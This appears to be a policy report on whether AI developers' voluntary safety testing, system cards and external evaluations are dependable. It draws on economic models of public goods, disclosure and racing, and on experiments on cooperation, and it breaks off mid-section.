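# When voluntary provision of safety tools and evaluations by AI developers is dependable

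## What AI developers provide, and what would make it dependable

Companies that train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangers before selling them, publish reports on the results, let some outsiders run their own tests, and give away some of their testing software. Much of this work is voluntary, meaning that no law requires it, even if the company has publicly promised to do it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that as of December 2025 developers took part in outside testing by choice, and that a few of them accounted for most of it. Governments, customers and rival companies all use the results, so it matters how far they can rely on developers to keep providing them, and what changes when a law requires it.

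A developer pays for a safety test, but other people share the benefit. Tests use computing power and staff time, which evaluators have to weigh against thoroughness, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public testing bodies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that hosting outside testers may also slow or displace a company's other work. When a company finds and repairs a flaw, it also protects people who never bought the product, and rivals who hear of the flaw learn what to look for without paying for the test. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because they pay for it up front and some of the benefits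 go to others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives an example of this difficulty. Two people each value a shared good at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If only one pays, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each therefore does better by leaving the other to pay, so neither pays.

Developers do supply some safety tools and evaluations, although on that reasoning they should supply almost nothing. They do so partly because they also gain from their own tests. Brundage and colleagues write that rigorous outside scrutiny can catch problems before they become expensive incidents, reassure business customers and help a company win contracts. A supplier can also pay for a shared good out of something it sells. British lighthouses shone for every passing ship, and their owners often recovered the cost through dues on ships that used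 the ports. A developer can likewise pay for safety tests with what it earns from selling access to a model. Reasoning alone cannot settle whether such gains are large enough, or whether they last when a rival is about to release first.

### What developers supply

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might ask the model several hundred chemistry questions and have a second model grade the answers. The score depends on how hard the evaluator tries. A model given clumsy instructions may fail at tasks it could manage, so a careless evaluation can make it look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is.

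Red-teamers look for weaknesses in a model or its safeguards by trying to make them fail. For example, a red-teamer might keep rewording a forbidden request until the model answers it.

Developers report on both kinds of work in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model about its abilities, tests and safeguards. (An older name is "model card".)

An external evaluator is a person or organization outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or examines its practices. Some are non-profits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), and others are businesses. Governments also run their own evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which both test models. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* cites independence from company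 interests as a main reason to want external evaluators.

Outsiders also need a safety interface, which is a channel through which they can test or monitor a model, such as research access or a way to report flaws. For example, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to use the company's next models early. Interfaces vary widely in how much they let an evaluator see, and most evaluators get no more access than ordinary customers.

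### Which of these are public goods

A good is public, regardless of who pays for it, if one party's use leaves as much for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. National defence meets both conditions. A film in a cinema meets only the first, because one viewer's enjoyment takes nothing from another's, but the owner can turn away anyone without a ticket. Economists call this a club good. A sandwich meets neither condition and is a private good.

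Four things that developers or testing bodies supply come out differently.

| What is supplied | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the supplier keep others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free evaluation software | No | Not after release | Public good |
| A published system card | No | Not after publication | Public good |
| Pre-release access for a government tester | Yes, somewhat: each tester takes up staff and computing time | Yes | Closed, and closer to a private good |
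| A warning shared among a few companies | No | Yes | Club good |

Evaluation software is the clearest case, though the tests it includes can become less useful over time. Inspect, from AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, both come with many public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One person's use of them doesn't limit anyone else's. But if a developer trains a model on the questions, deliberately or not, the model may score higher than it would on unseen ones, which makes the benchmark less informative for everyone. Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping questions or answers private, but that limits other people's access to the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats maintaining such tests as work that public money should fund, like maintaining measurement standards.

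A system card becomes a public good only when the developer publishes it. Until then, the developer can decide who, if anyone, sees the results.

When developers give governments access that the public doesn't have, the public still gets some of the benefit. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and CAISI found safety problems in models before release and that the developers then addressed them. Those fixes benefited everyone who later used the models.

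AI companies warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. In testimony, its executive director, Meserole (2026), named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the members agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that they have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). xAI, another frontier developer, is not on Meserole's list, so it is not entitled to those warnings.

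The sorting affects who would notice a failure. Any journalist can see that a system card is missing, but if one company stops passing warnings to five others, people outside the group may never find out.

### Four arrangements

Developers supply safety tools and evaluations with very different levels of commitment. The least binding form is unprompted supply, where a developer releases a tool or opens a research programme without having said it would, so it can stop at any time without breaking its word.

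A developer that stops providing safety tools or evaluations after publicly promising them risks some damage to its reputation. Leading developers made such promises at the White House in 2023. More recently, as Charnock and colleagues recount, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to take in outside evaluators with access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar commitment. Developers' written policies commit them to less. Anthropic's provides for tests by external parties "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's uses the same phrase, and OpenAI's provides for work with outsiders "when available and feasible". Under any of these wordings, a developer can skip a test without breaking its promise, because it decides what is appropriate or feasible.

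Only the developer and the tester can enforce a contract between them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces clauses from such contracts. The tester signs a non-disclosure agreement and needs OpenAI's written approval to publish. The confidential material includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, that it never makes payment depend on the results, and that several testers, including METR, have published after review. Even if all of that is true, the clauses put most of the duties on the tester and give the public no rights. METR had even less freedom in its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* describes that work as informal pilots or research collaborations and says METR had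 no right to disclose its findings outside the companies.

The last arrangement is mandated access, a legal duty to publish information or to let named outsiders test or inspect. These duties vary in what they require. Charnock and colleagues describe two in Illinois's SB 315. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and a company could meet that requirement by describing a rather thin approach. They must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply, which at least requires them to let an outsider in. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

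These arrangements often overlap. A company legally required to hire an evaluator will still sign a contract with that evaluator, and the contract may contain an approval clause.

### Five tests of dependability

Dependable supply has to hold up on five points, and a developer can do well on one while failing another.

1. Supply: is the thing supplied at all? A developer may publish no system card for a model, or may let no external evaluator near it.

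2. Completeness: does it cover what matters? System cards often leave out how testers worked, and some do not name the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the hardest version, in which an auditor must confirm that a company has brought every relevant system and training run to light. An outsider cannot ask about a model whose existence the company has not disclosed. Nor has the industry settled on what it ought to disclose, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, observe.

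3. Timing: does it come in time to matter? A finding that arrives before release can delay or change the product; afterwards it can only limit the damage. Findings also go stale. Developers frequently update their systems without giving outsiders another look, and a conclusion that was accurate on the day may mislead within weeks.

4. Suppression: can the supplier hold back what testers find? The power does harm even if the supplier never uses it, because a reader who sees no bad news cannot tell whether there was none. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluator, give the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive details, and have the evaluator state whether the removals affect the conclusions.

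5. Persistence: does supply continue when it becomes costly? The cost may be a missed launch date, an embarrassing result or the risk of a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a release can go ahead. They also warn that if only some companies submit to scrutiny, the responsible ones carry a cost that their competitors avoid. A good record from years when testing cost little is weak evidence on this point.

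Suppose a company called Calder plans to release a model on 1 June. Its policy promises outside testing of every "major" model for help with biological weapons. Calder hires an evaluator under a contract that requires Calder's approval before publication, and on 18 May gives it access to a version of the model with all safeguards on. The evaluator tries forty scenarios and gets dangerous help in three. Calder fixes two of the faults. Fixing the third would take a month, and a rival has just released a comparable model, so Calder releases its model on 1 June with the third fault unfixed. Calder states in its system card that outside experts tested the model and that it fixed problems they found. In August it approves the evaluator's report for publication without the third fault, which it classes as confidential. In September it gives the model new tools for planning laboratory work, labels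 the update minor and commissions no outside test.

Calder passes on supply in June because the test took place and the card appeared. It fails on completeness for two reasons. The evaluator never had access to the model without its safeguards, so nobody outside Calder knows what the model could do for someone who got round them, and the card omits the fault that remained. The result on timing is mixed, since two weeks was long enough to fix two faults but not the third, and the public had to wait until August for a report. Calder fails on suppression because the contract let it decide whether to withhold parts of the report, and it would have failed even if it had withheld nothing. It fails on persistence in September, when it skipped another round of testing that would have delayed the update. Skipping that round did not break Calder's promise, which covered only "major" models.

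A law requiring outside testing of every release and significant update would have changed what happened in September. It would not have changed the approval clause unless it also covered such clauses, and the evaluator might still have received only the version with safeguards on. A different contract in May could have addressed both problems, if Calder had wanted one. Someone who had read only the system card on 1 June could have answered the question about supply but none of the other four.

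## Economic models of voluntary provision and disclosure

Calder, the invented company, skipped its September test because it would have delayed an update and no promise or law required it. Economists have studied choices like this for decades, mostly outside AI. Their models identify conditions under which a self-interested company supplies something that others share, and some give the exact point at which it stops. The models can't predict how much testing a particular developer will do.

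### Paying for a shared test suite

Suppose five developers could all use the same suite of safety tests. The suite costs 10 to build, and each developer gains 4 once it exists. Together they would gain 20, twice the cost. But a developer that builds the suite alone pays 10 for a gain of 4, so none of them builds it.

If they split the bill, each would be 2 better off. But each would do even better if the others paid, as was true for the two people who faced a cost of 150.

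Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that free riding gets worse as groups grow. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found that in the standard model of charitable giving, the share of people who contribute falls to zero as the economy grows. Since many people in large economies do give, Andreoni concluded that the model needs other motives for giving.

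A private benefit is one such motive. Suppose one of the five developers would gain a further 7 from building the suite, perhaps because a large customer wants to see it. Its total gain is now 11, so it builds the suite and the other four use it for free. But if the suite would also expose flaws in that developer's model, costing it 3, its total gain falls to 8 and it no longer builds the suite.

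The threat of a law can make the developer start building the suite again. Suppose legislators are considering a law that would cost the developer 20, and they are more likely to pass it if nobody builds the suite. Building the suite leaves the developer 2 short of breaking even, so it builds if inaction would raise the chance of the law by more than 10 percentage points, since that would add more than 2 to the law's expected cost.

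| What the developer takes into account | Its gain from building | Cost | Does it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its share of the common benefit | 4 | 10 | No |
| The same, plus a private gain of 7 | 11 | 10 | Yes |
| The same, minus a loss of 3 from exposing its flaws | 8 | 10 | No |
| The same, plus avoiding a 15-point rise in the chance of a law costing 20 | 11 | 10 | Yes |

A bigger threat of legislation isn't always better. If the law would also cost each of the other four developers 20, each of them would build the suite once inaction raised the chance of the law by more than 30 points. At 40 points, any of the five would rather build the suite than have nobody build it, but each would still prefer that another developer did, so they might all wait.

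Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, analysed purchases that produce both a private and a public benefit. They found that if the private benefit becomes more valuable as other people contribute, one contribution encourages the next, and free-riding can shrink as the group grows, the reverse of Olson's conclusion. For example, a developer might gain more from publishing its scores in a common format once its rivals do so, because customers can then compare them. If customers are satisfied once any developer has published, one developer's publication instead discourages others from publishing.

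Cornes and Sandler also showed that identical contributors can end up contributing very unequal amounts, with one supplying most of the good because it expects little from the others. So if one developer releases far more safety tools than a similar rival, that alone doesn't show that it cares more about safety.

Moving money between contributors may not help either. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) proved in *On the private provision of public goods* that a small redistribution of wealth among people who already contribute leaves the total supply unchanged, because each person changes their contribution by the amount they gained or lost. The result assumes that contributors care about how much of the good exists but not about who supplied it. A developer that wins customers with its own test suite violates that assumption, so a grant to that developer could increase the total.

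### What readers infer from silence

A developer that has run a test still has to decide whether to publish the result. One theory predicts that nearly all developers will publish, including those with poor results.

Suppose developers' safety work is scored by quality from 0 to 100, and the scores are spread evenly across that range. Each developer knows its own score, and customers pay more for a developer they believe to be safer. A developer can publish its score at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie.

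If every developer stays silent, customers assume that each one has an average score of 50. Every developer that scores above 50 then gains by publishing its score. Customers realise that those still silent score between 0 and 50, so they assume 25. Everyone above 25 then publishes, and the assumed score of the rest falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. In the end, only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

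A law requiring publication would add very little if unravelling worked perfectly, but unravelling depends on several conditions holding at once. Publishing has to be free, and readers have to trust what developers publish. Readers also have to know that the developer has a result, notice that it is missing, and draw the right conclusion. Experimenters have since tested in the laboratory whether readers do this. The developer also has to care what those readers think, which is doubtful for the most serious dangers, because a business buying a coding assistant may not pay extra for a model that is less useful to a stranger who wants to build a weapon.

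*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) models disclosure when publishing harms the discloser, for example by giving rivals useful information. Suppose the harm to a developer is equivalent to losing 15 points from its score. Let T be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Every developer below T stays silent, so customers assume that a silent developer scores half of T. A developer at T that publishes gets T minus 15. The two are equal when T is 30, so developers scoring below 30 stay silent.

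At that point customers assume that a silent developer scores 15. A developer with a score of 40 publishes, because it gains 25 by doing so, more than the cost of 15. A developer with a score of 20 would gain only 5, so it stays silent. Every developer scoring below 30 does the same, and customers can't tell a score of 2 from a score of 29. If the cost rises to 20, the cut-off rises to 40.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that firms can also stay silent when publishing is free, if readers aren't sure whether they have anything to publish. Suppose 10 of 90 developers have run no test and can't prove it, and the other 80 have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100.

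Twenty of those 80 have scores below 25, with an average of 12.5. If they keep quiet, customers can't tell them apart from the 10 developers that never ran a test, whose average quality is 50. The average across all 30 silent developers is 25, so a tested developer does better by staying silent if its score is below 25 and by publishing if its score is above 25. If 40 of the 90 developers had run no test, the cut-off would rise from 25 to 40.

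The two explanations call for different remedies. If developers can stay silent because outsiders do not know whether they ran a given test, a law could require them only to state whether they did. Those hiding bad results could no longer be mistaken for developers that had not tested, and unravelling could begin again. A contract that stopped an external evaluator from saying that it had tested a model would have the opposite effect. If developers stay silent because of the cost of publishing, a statement that a test took place changes nothing, because everyone scoring below 30 would still rather keep the score private. A law would have to require the score itself or reduce the cost of publishing, for example by letting developers remove details that help rivals.

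### Volunteering to head off a law

The test-suite example assumed the threat of a law without explaining it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models where such a threat comes from and how companies respond to it. Citizens can get a law only through political action, which takes effort and money. Companies know this, and can voluntarily do enough that citizens no longer find political action worthwhile.

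Suppose a law would require testing that the public values at 50, and campaigning for the law would cost the public 15. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up 35 better off. If companies volunteer testing worth 35, a campaign would gain only another 15, which is what it costs. The companies can therefore stop at 35 and avoid the law.

In this example, voluntary supply falls short of the law by exactly the cost of campaigning. If campaigning cost only 5, companies would have to volunteer 45. If it cost more than 50, they wouldn't have to volunteer anything. So a developer could become much less willing to test simply because a law had become harder to pass, even if the danger and the cost of the tests stayed the same.

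Maxwell and colleagues also studied companies' releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in conservation group membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led companies to release less. This supports the theory, though people who join conservation groups may also put pressure on companies in other ways, such as boycotts. Governments similarly threaten drug companies with compulsory licences.

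The public isn't necessarily worse off under this kind of bargain, because it gets 35 without a campaign, the same amount it would have had left after paying for one. But this assumes that the voluntary testing lasts as long as the law would have. A company can withdraw a voluntary programme at short notice, and by then the campaigners may have moved on. The public may also accept too little. According to *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict environmental rules, especially when every company in an industry joined.

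### A reputation shared by the whole industry

Concern for its reputation might keep a developer testing after the threat of a law has faded, but the developer shares part of that reputation with the rest of the industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses how an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, would damage AI companies as a group. A developer that prevents such an accident also protects its rivals' reputations, and they pay nothing for it, as in the test-suite problem.

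*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993 working paper; journal article 1996) explains how a group's reputation forms and why it can be hard to repair. Outsiders see each member's past conduct imperfectly, so they judge a member partly by what they know of its record and partly by how the group has behaved. If they saw past conduct perfectly, they would judge each member on its own record and the group's reputation wouldn't matter. No member would have a reason to behave well if outsiders saw none of its past conduct.

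In Tirole's model, some people are always honest, some always cheat, and opportunists do whichever benefits them more. Employers offer the most valuable work only to people they trust. They may discover that a person has cheated before, and this is more likely the more often the person has cheated.

Suppose that cheating becomes unusually profitable for one period, and the opportunists all cheat. Their damaged records leave them with less to gain from honesty, so they keep cheating. Employers become suspicious of everyone in the group, including newcomers with clean records, because they can't tell who is new. If members leave the group slowly, the suspicion lasts so long that newcomers also do better by cheating. Their cheating prolongs the suspicion for the next arrivals, so the group can remain distrusted long after everyone who cheated in the first period has left.

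A one-period crackdown doesn't reverse this, because trust returns only after good conduct has continued for some minimum number of periods. Tirole offers this asymmetry as a suggestive example, not a general result.

Unlike the people in this model, frontier developers are few and known to the public by name, so each should bear more of the consequences of its own conduct. Still, few outsiders can tell a careful safety test from a careless one, and those who can't must judge a developer by their opinion of the industry. A detailed report from an external evaluator would let a careful developer keep more of the credit for its own work.

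An industry body that can expel members could also help. Tirole makes a similar point about car makers. Buyers judge the brand because they don't know which workers built their car, but the manufacturer can see which workers do poor work and dismiss them.

### Model providers and their business customers

Many people use a frontier model through another company's product, and that company may do its own safety work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to several competing businesses. In Tsoy's example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the main version of the model, such accidents cost the agencies money but cost the provider nothing directly.

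The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model, decides how much further training to pay for, and competes with the other agencies for customers.

The provider doesn't pay for accidents, but it still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model saves the agencies money and they will pay more for it. But the provider gets only part of that saving. Suppose some extra training would cost the provider 12 and save each of five agencies 4. The total saving is 20, so the training is worth doing. But if bargaining gives the provider half, it gets back only 10 and doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider to go ahead, but each negotiates alone, so they don't.

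The shortfall can be large. Tsoy's formulas include a parameter for how well the provider's training carries over to the agencies' tasks. Suppose this parameter is one-half, the agencies pay by subscription and do some training themselves, and the two sides have equal bargaining power. The provider then does only about a quarter of the training that would maximise the whole industry's profit. A shortfall isn't certain, though, because competition between the agencies can make them willing to pay more for safety than is good for their joint profits.

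That competition also leads the agencies together to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when it decides how much to invest.

More competition doesn't always produce more safety, because it also reduces the profits that agencies use to pay for training. In Tsoy's model, adding agencies lowers the level of safety each one aims for. Total investment can therefore fall at first, and it rises again only when there are so many agencies that the provider finds it worthwhile to do most of the training itself.

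These results cover a limited range of harms. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. A travel agency loses money when its chatbot gives bad advice, so it will pay to prevent that. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger plan an attack. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly argues that market forces encourage care mainly where risks are small or come from accidents with a company's own products. It adds that a company without enough assets to pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent one.

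Tsoy also assumes that the agencies are alike, that access to AI doesn't let one of them drive out the rest, and that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly. Under those assumptions, a legal minimum for safety never reduces total investment, although a very strict one might make the provider leave the market. Making the provider liable for part of the agencies' existing accident costs only raises the fee it charges.

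Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, concluded that weak legal minimums can make AI less safe. In their model, a provider builds an AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The two agree in advance how to share the revenue, and safer products earn more.

Suppose the provider and the specialist share revenue equally, and revenue equals the product's final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. With no law, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

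Now suppose a law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of at least 0.4, which it already exceeds. The law makes the product less safe, because the provider can now add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. Doing so slightly raises the provider's profit.

| Legal minimum | Safety the provider adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
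|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without the law, the provider would lose by doing this, because the specialist would still add only 0.25 and the less safe product would earn too little. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A lower one has no effect, and one above 0.5 can't make the product less safe than it was. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak minimum backfires whenever the two companies share the revenue and their costs rise in this way.

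They also found that well-chosen minimums for both companies can leave both better off, as in the last row of the table. The companies couldn't reach that outcome by agreement alone, because once the provider had done its part, the specialist would make more money by adding only 0.25. The law lets each company rely on the other, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

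Tsoy's model doesn't reproduce the backfiring effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to the cost formula that Laufer and colleagues used and to their leaving out competition and a detailed bargaining process. The key difference is how the second company responds when the provider does less. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever it receives, so it fills the gap only if the law forces it to. In Tsoy's model, each extra unit of training costs the same, and the agencies train until they reach a fixed target, so they fill the gap even without a law. A legal minimum below their target therefore requires nothing new of them, and the provider gains nothing by cutting back.

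The timing of the bargaining also matters. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after training, so it earns less if it has trained less. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies fix the provider's share of the revenue before training. Anyone considering a weak rule for businesses that use AI models would therefore want to know whether those businesses already make up for what the provider leaves out, and whether they pay less for a less safe model.

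### Racing, holding back and hidden progress

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government making them. Unlike Tsoy, they centre their model on catastrophe.

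In one model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. While the more capable company's AI is above that threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. The companies race if both go at full speed, and they pace if neither improves its AI faster than the threshold rises.

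Suppose that each unit of a company's own progress raises its profits by 2, each unit of its rival's progress lowers them by 1, and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. A company that slows from racing to pacing gives up half a unit of progress per unit of time. If it slows alone, its profit growth falls by 1. If both companies slow, each one's profit growth falls by only 0.5, because each also benefits from its rival's slower progress.

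Fudenberg and Koh show that the result depends on how these two numbers compare with the risk of disaster. In the simplest case, the risk is constant whenever the companies are above the threshold:

- Below 0.5 per unit of time, even a joint slowdown costs more than it saves. The companies race, and lasting restraint is not an equilibrium.
- Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome can last. Both companies would be better off pacing, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to keep racing.
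- Above 1, a company would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does. Pacing can last, and constant racing by both can't.

Expectations matter most in the middle range. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. The company earns 0.3448 if it races too, and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and then races. This small difference is enough to keep both racing.

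They also found that companies are more likely to pace when they are more patient or when safety research moves faster. Faster safety research makes racing less dangerous, but it also shrinks the extra progress from racing, and the second effect is stronger.

The model measures danger only by the profits that the companies would lose, so a risk that most people would find intolerable could still be low enough for the companies to race. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the harm to everyone else. Their model has only two companies, both of which know the size of the risk. Safety research in the model advances on its own, so the model can't show whether either company would pay for it.

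So far, Fudenberg and Koh have assumed that each company can see exactly how capable its rival is. But companies often use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. In the middle range, companies hold back because each expects the other to start racing if it breaks away. A delay weakens that threat. If a company doing safety research advances at half of full speed, a rival that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The first company can then start racing too, but only at the same speed as its rival, so it never catches up.

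When the risk is in this middle range, restraint can survive only up to a maximum delay, which depends on the level of risk. With the profit rates above and the discount rate from Fudenberg and Koh's example, their formula gives a maximum of about 0.6 units of time when the risk is 0.9 and about 0.09 when it is 0.6. Restraint cannot survive even the shortest delay when the risk is below this range, but it can survive a delay of any length when the risk is above it.

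Companies could therefore gain by agreeing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an external evaluator such as METR, working inside a company, could reveal that progress. A developer would then have a selfish reason to let an evaluator in, since its rival would have less cause to race out of fear. But both companies would have to let an evaluator in, because otherwise the one that didn't could still build up a lead in secret.

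## Controlled experiments on contribution, disclosure and auditing

Companies in economic models leave others to pay because economists assume they care only about profit. Experimenters can test such assumptions by having people make choices with real money. People in these experiments often behave differently from the companies in the models, though not always in ways that make voluntary provision more dependable.

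### Contributing to a shared project

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of their money to put into a project that pays everyone in the group. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) report a game played by 112 students in Zurich in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per round. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group got back 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor got back only 0.4.

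If all four students contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If one keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything, that one ends with 44 and the others with 24. A student always earns most in a given round by contributing nothing. The developers who could all use the same test suite have a similar incentive not to contribute.

Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 earlier experiments in which players began by contributing 40 to 60% of their money on average. But in the last round, 73% of the 1,042 players contributed nothing.

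*Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traced this decline to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to give a little less than the others. Suppose everyone in a group gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round. If they start at 10 tokens each, they give 8 in the second round, 6.4 in the third and only about 1.3 in the tenth. Contributions almost disappear even though nobody set out to free-ride. A shared testing programme could shrink in the same way if each developer did slightly less than it believed its rivals were doing.

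The Zurich students played ten rounds of the ordinary game and ten in which they could punish one another. In the punishment rounds, each student saw what the other three had contributed and could then pay to reduce their earnings. One penalty point cost the punisher 1 token and cut the other student's earnings for that round by 10%. Ten points cost 30 tokens and cut them to zero. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new group every round.

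Punishing someone costs money, and a student who will never knowingly meet that person again gains nothing from it. If all the students had been purely selfish, nobody would have punished and the option would have made no difference. It made a large difference:

| Groups | Could students punish? | Average contribution in the final round (out of 20) | Share contributing nothing in the final round |
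|---|---|---|---|
| New every round | No | 1.9 | 75% |
| New every round | Yes | 12.3 | 8% |
| Same throughout | No | 3.2 | 53% |
| Same throughout | Yes | 18.2 | 0% |

Students mostly punished those who gave less than the rest of their group. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 penalty points on average, enough to take away about two-thirds of that round's earnings. Students in these groups who contributed less than the full 20 tokens and were penalized gave more in the next round 89% of the time.

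In a longer working paper with the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999) report that students earned roughly 40% less in the first round with punishment than in the first round without it. The fixed groups were better off with punishment from the fourth round onwards, but the changing groups were better off only in the last two rounds.

Contributions also depended on the threat of punishment remaining in place. In two of the sessions with changing groups, students played the ten punishment rounds first and gave about 12 tokens each. Their contributions dropped as soon as the experimenters removed the option to punish, and were just below 2 tokens eight rounds later. If developers test mainly because they fear a law, their record under that threat may similarly be a poor guide to what they would do after it fades.

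These students earned about $32 each for a two-hour session, so generosity cost them very little, while a developer that delays a release could lose far more. On the other hand, a handful of companies that know one another and expect to compete for years should find it easier than the students did to reward or punish past conduct. The experimenters deliberately prevented students from building reputations. Students never learned one another's identities, and even those in fixed groups couldn't tell which member had free-ridden in an earlier round.

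The students knew exactly how many tokens each person had given, but an AI developer can't easily tell whether a rival tested its model carefully. Developers also have no direct equivalent of penalty points. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could perhaps stop sharing warnings with a company that skipped its tests, but they would first have to find out that it had.

### Racing against one rival

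In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simplified AI race in which two players repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

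Unsafe choices made a player more likely to suffer a setback if they won or tied the race. Depending on the version of the game, a player who always chose Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback. The researchers had predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher. But players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. The researchers also separately measured players' general willingness to take risks, but it did not predict their choices.

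Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8 or 1.9.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the same estimates suggest that a player who was further behind was slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again.

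The result about copying a rival fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a company facing a moderate risk of disaster holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same. But the researchers found this pattern after their original predictions failed, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have acted more safely without competition. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm many people who had no part in the decision to release it.

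### Interpreting silence

Unravelling depends on readers treating silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a two-player game. A sender has some information and decides whether to reveal it, and a receiver then decides how to act. The sender wants the receiver to think the news is good, while the receiver wants to judge it accurately.

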